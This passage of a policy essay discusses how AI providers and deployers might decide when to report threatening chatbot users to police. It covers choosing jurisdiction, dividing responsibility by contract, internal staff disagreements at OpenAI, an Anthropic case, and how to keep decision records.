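A model can gather the clues, suggest a country and draft the report. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses the similar task of working out which country's law applies to an AI system's own actions. The system could use live location data, information about the user or deployer, and an up-to-date legal database. The paper calls for tests of how accurately systems identify the applicable law, and leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to choose the jurisdiction.

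A person needs to decide whether to alert the police, even if models do well on such tests. Someone has to answer the dispatcher's questions, notice if the officer misunderstands, and take responsibility if armed police go to the wrong house.

The law doesn't settle whether that person should work for the provider or the deployer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the European Union's rules make providers responsible for reporting AI incidents, and that no other jurisdiction in the survey had a binding duty on providers in force. South Korea's voluntary guidelines for finance instead ask financial companies to report incidents that could threaten the financial system. These rules mostly cover AI systems that go wrong, not users who threaten people. Exame's *Como a OpenAI decide quando avisar a polícia sobre conversas no ChatGPT*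 (2026) reports that no Brazilian law required OpenAI to contact anyone in the farmer's case.

The provider should decide for its own consumer chatbot, because it has both the conversation and the account. For a deployer's app, the provider and deployer should agree in their contract on who decides. A bank with security staff on duty all night could decide for itself, since it knows its customers' addresses, but a counselling app with three employees probably couldn't. If the deployer doesn't answer within an agreed time, perhaps ten minutes when an attack is hours away, the provider should send what it has.

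The provider's own staff may disagree too. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a summer 2025 meeting where OpenAI staff used about ten cases to work out when to alert the police. Investigators wanted to report far more cases, while the legal team argued for more privacy. The company had reported a Tennessee student who seemed to be planning a school shooting, but it decided not to report a Texas teenager who role-played one in detail and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. As far as employees knew, he had not hurt anyone, but that doesn't prove the decision was right, since most people who pose a one-in-twenty risk never attack anyone.

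Investigators are better placed to judge the danger, and lawyers are better placed to explain what the company may send, so they should meet to write the criteria. Calling a meeting is impractical when an urgent threat appears in the middle of the night, so one manager on each shift should have the authority to decide. That manager should get a second opinion when there is time.

The target may also be the company itself. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks without publishing a threshold for doing so, and that one of them had allegedly threatened its chief executive. In such a case the company knows where the victim is, so choosing a country is easy. But its staff may be frightened or angry, so someone outside the threatened team should check whether they would have reported the same words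 about a stranger.

Whoever makes the decision should keep the main record. It should contain the evidence for each location, how sure the reviewer was, the time of each decision, what each authority received, who confirmed it, and any corrections. If a deployer and a provider each hold part of the evidence, they can use a shared case number and keep the customer's identity and the conversation in separate systems. Because the record describes an accusation that may be false, the company should delete it after a fixed period unless it is still needed for an investigation or a complaint.
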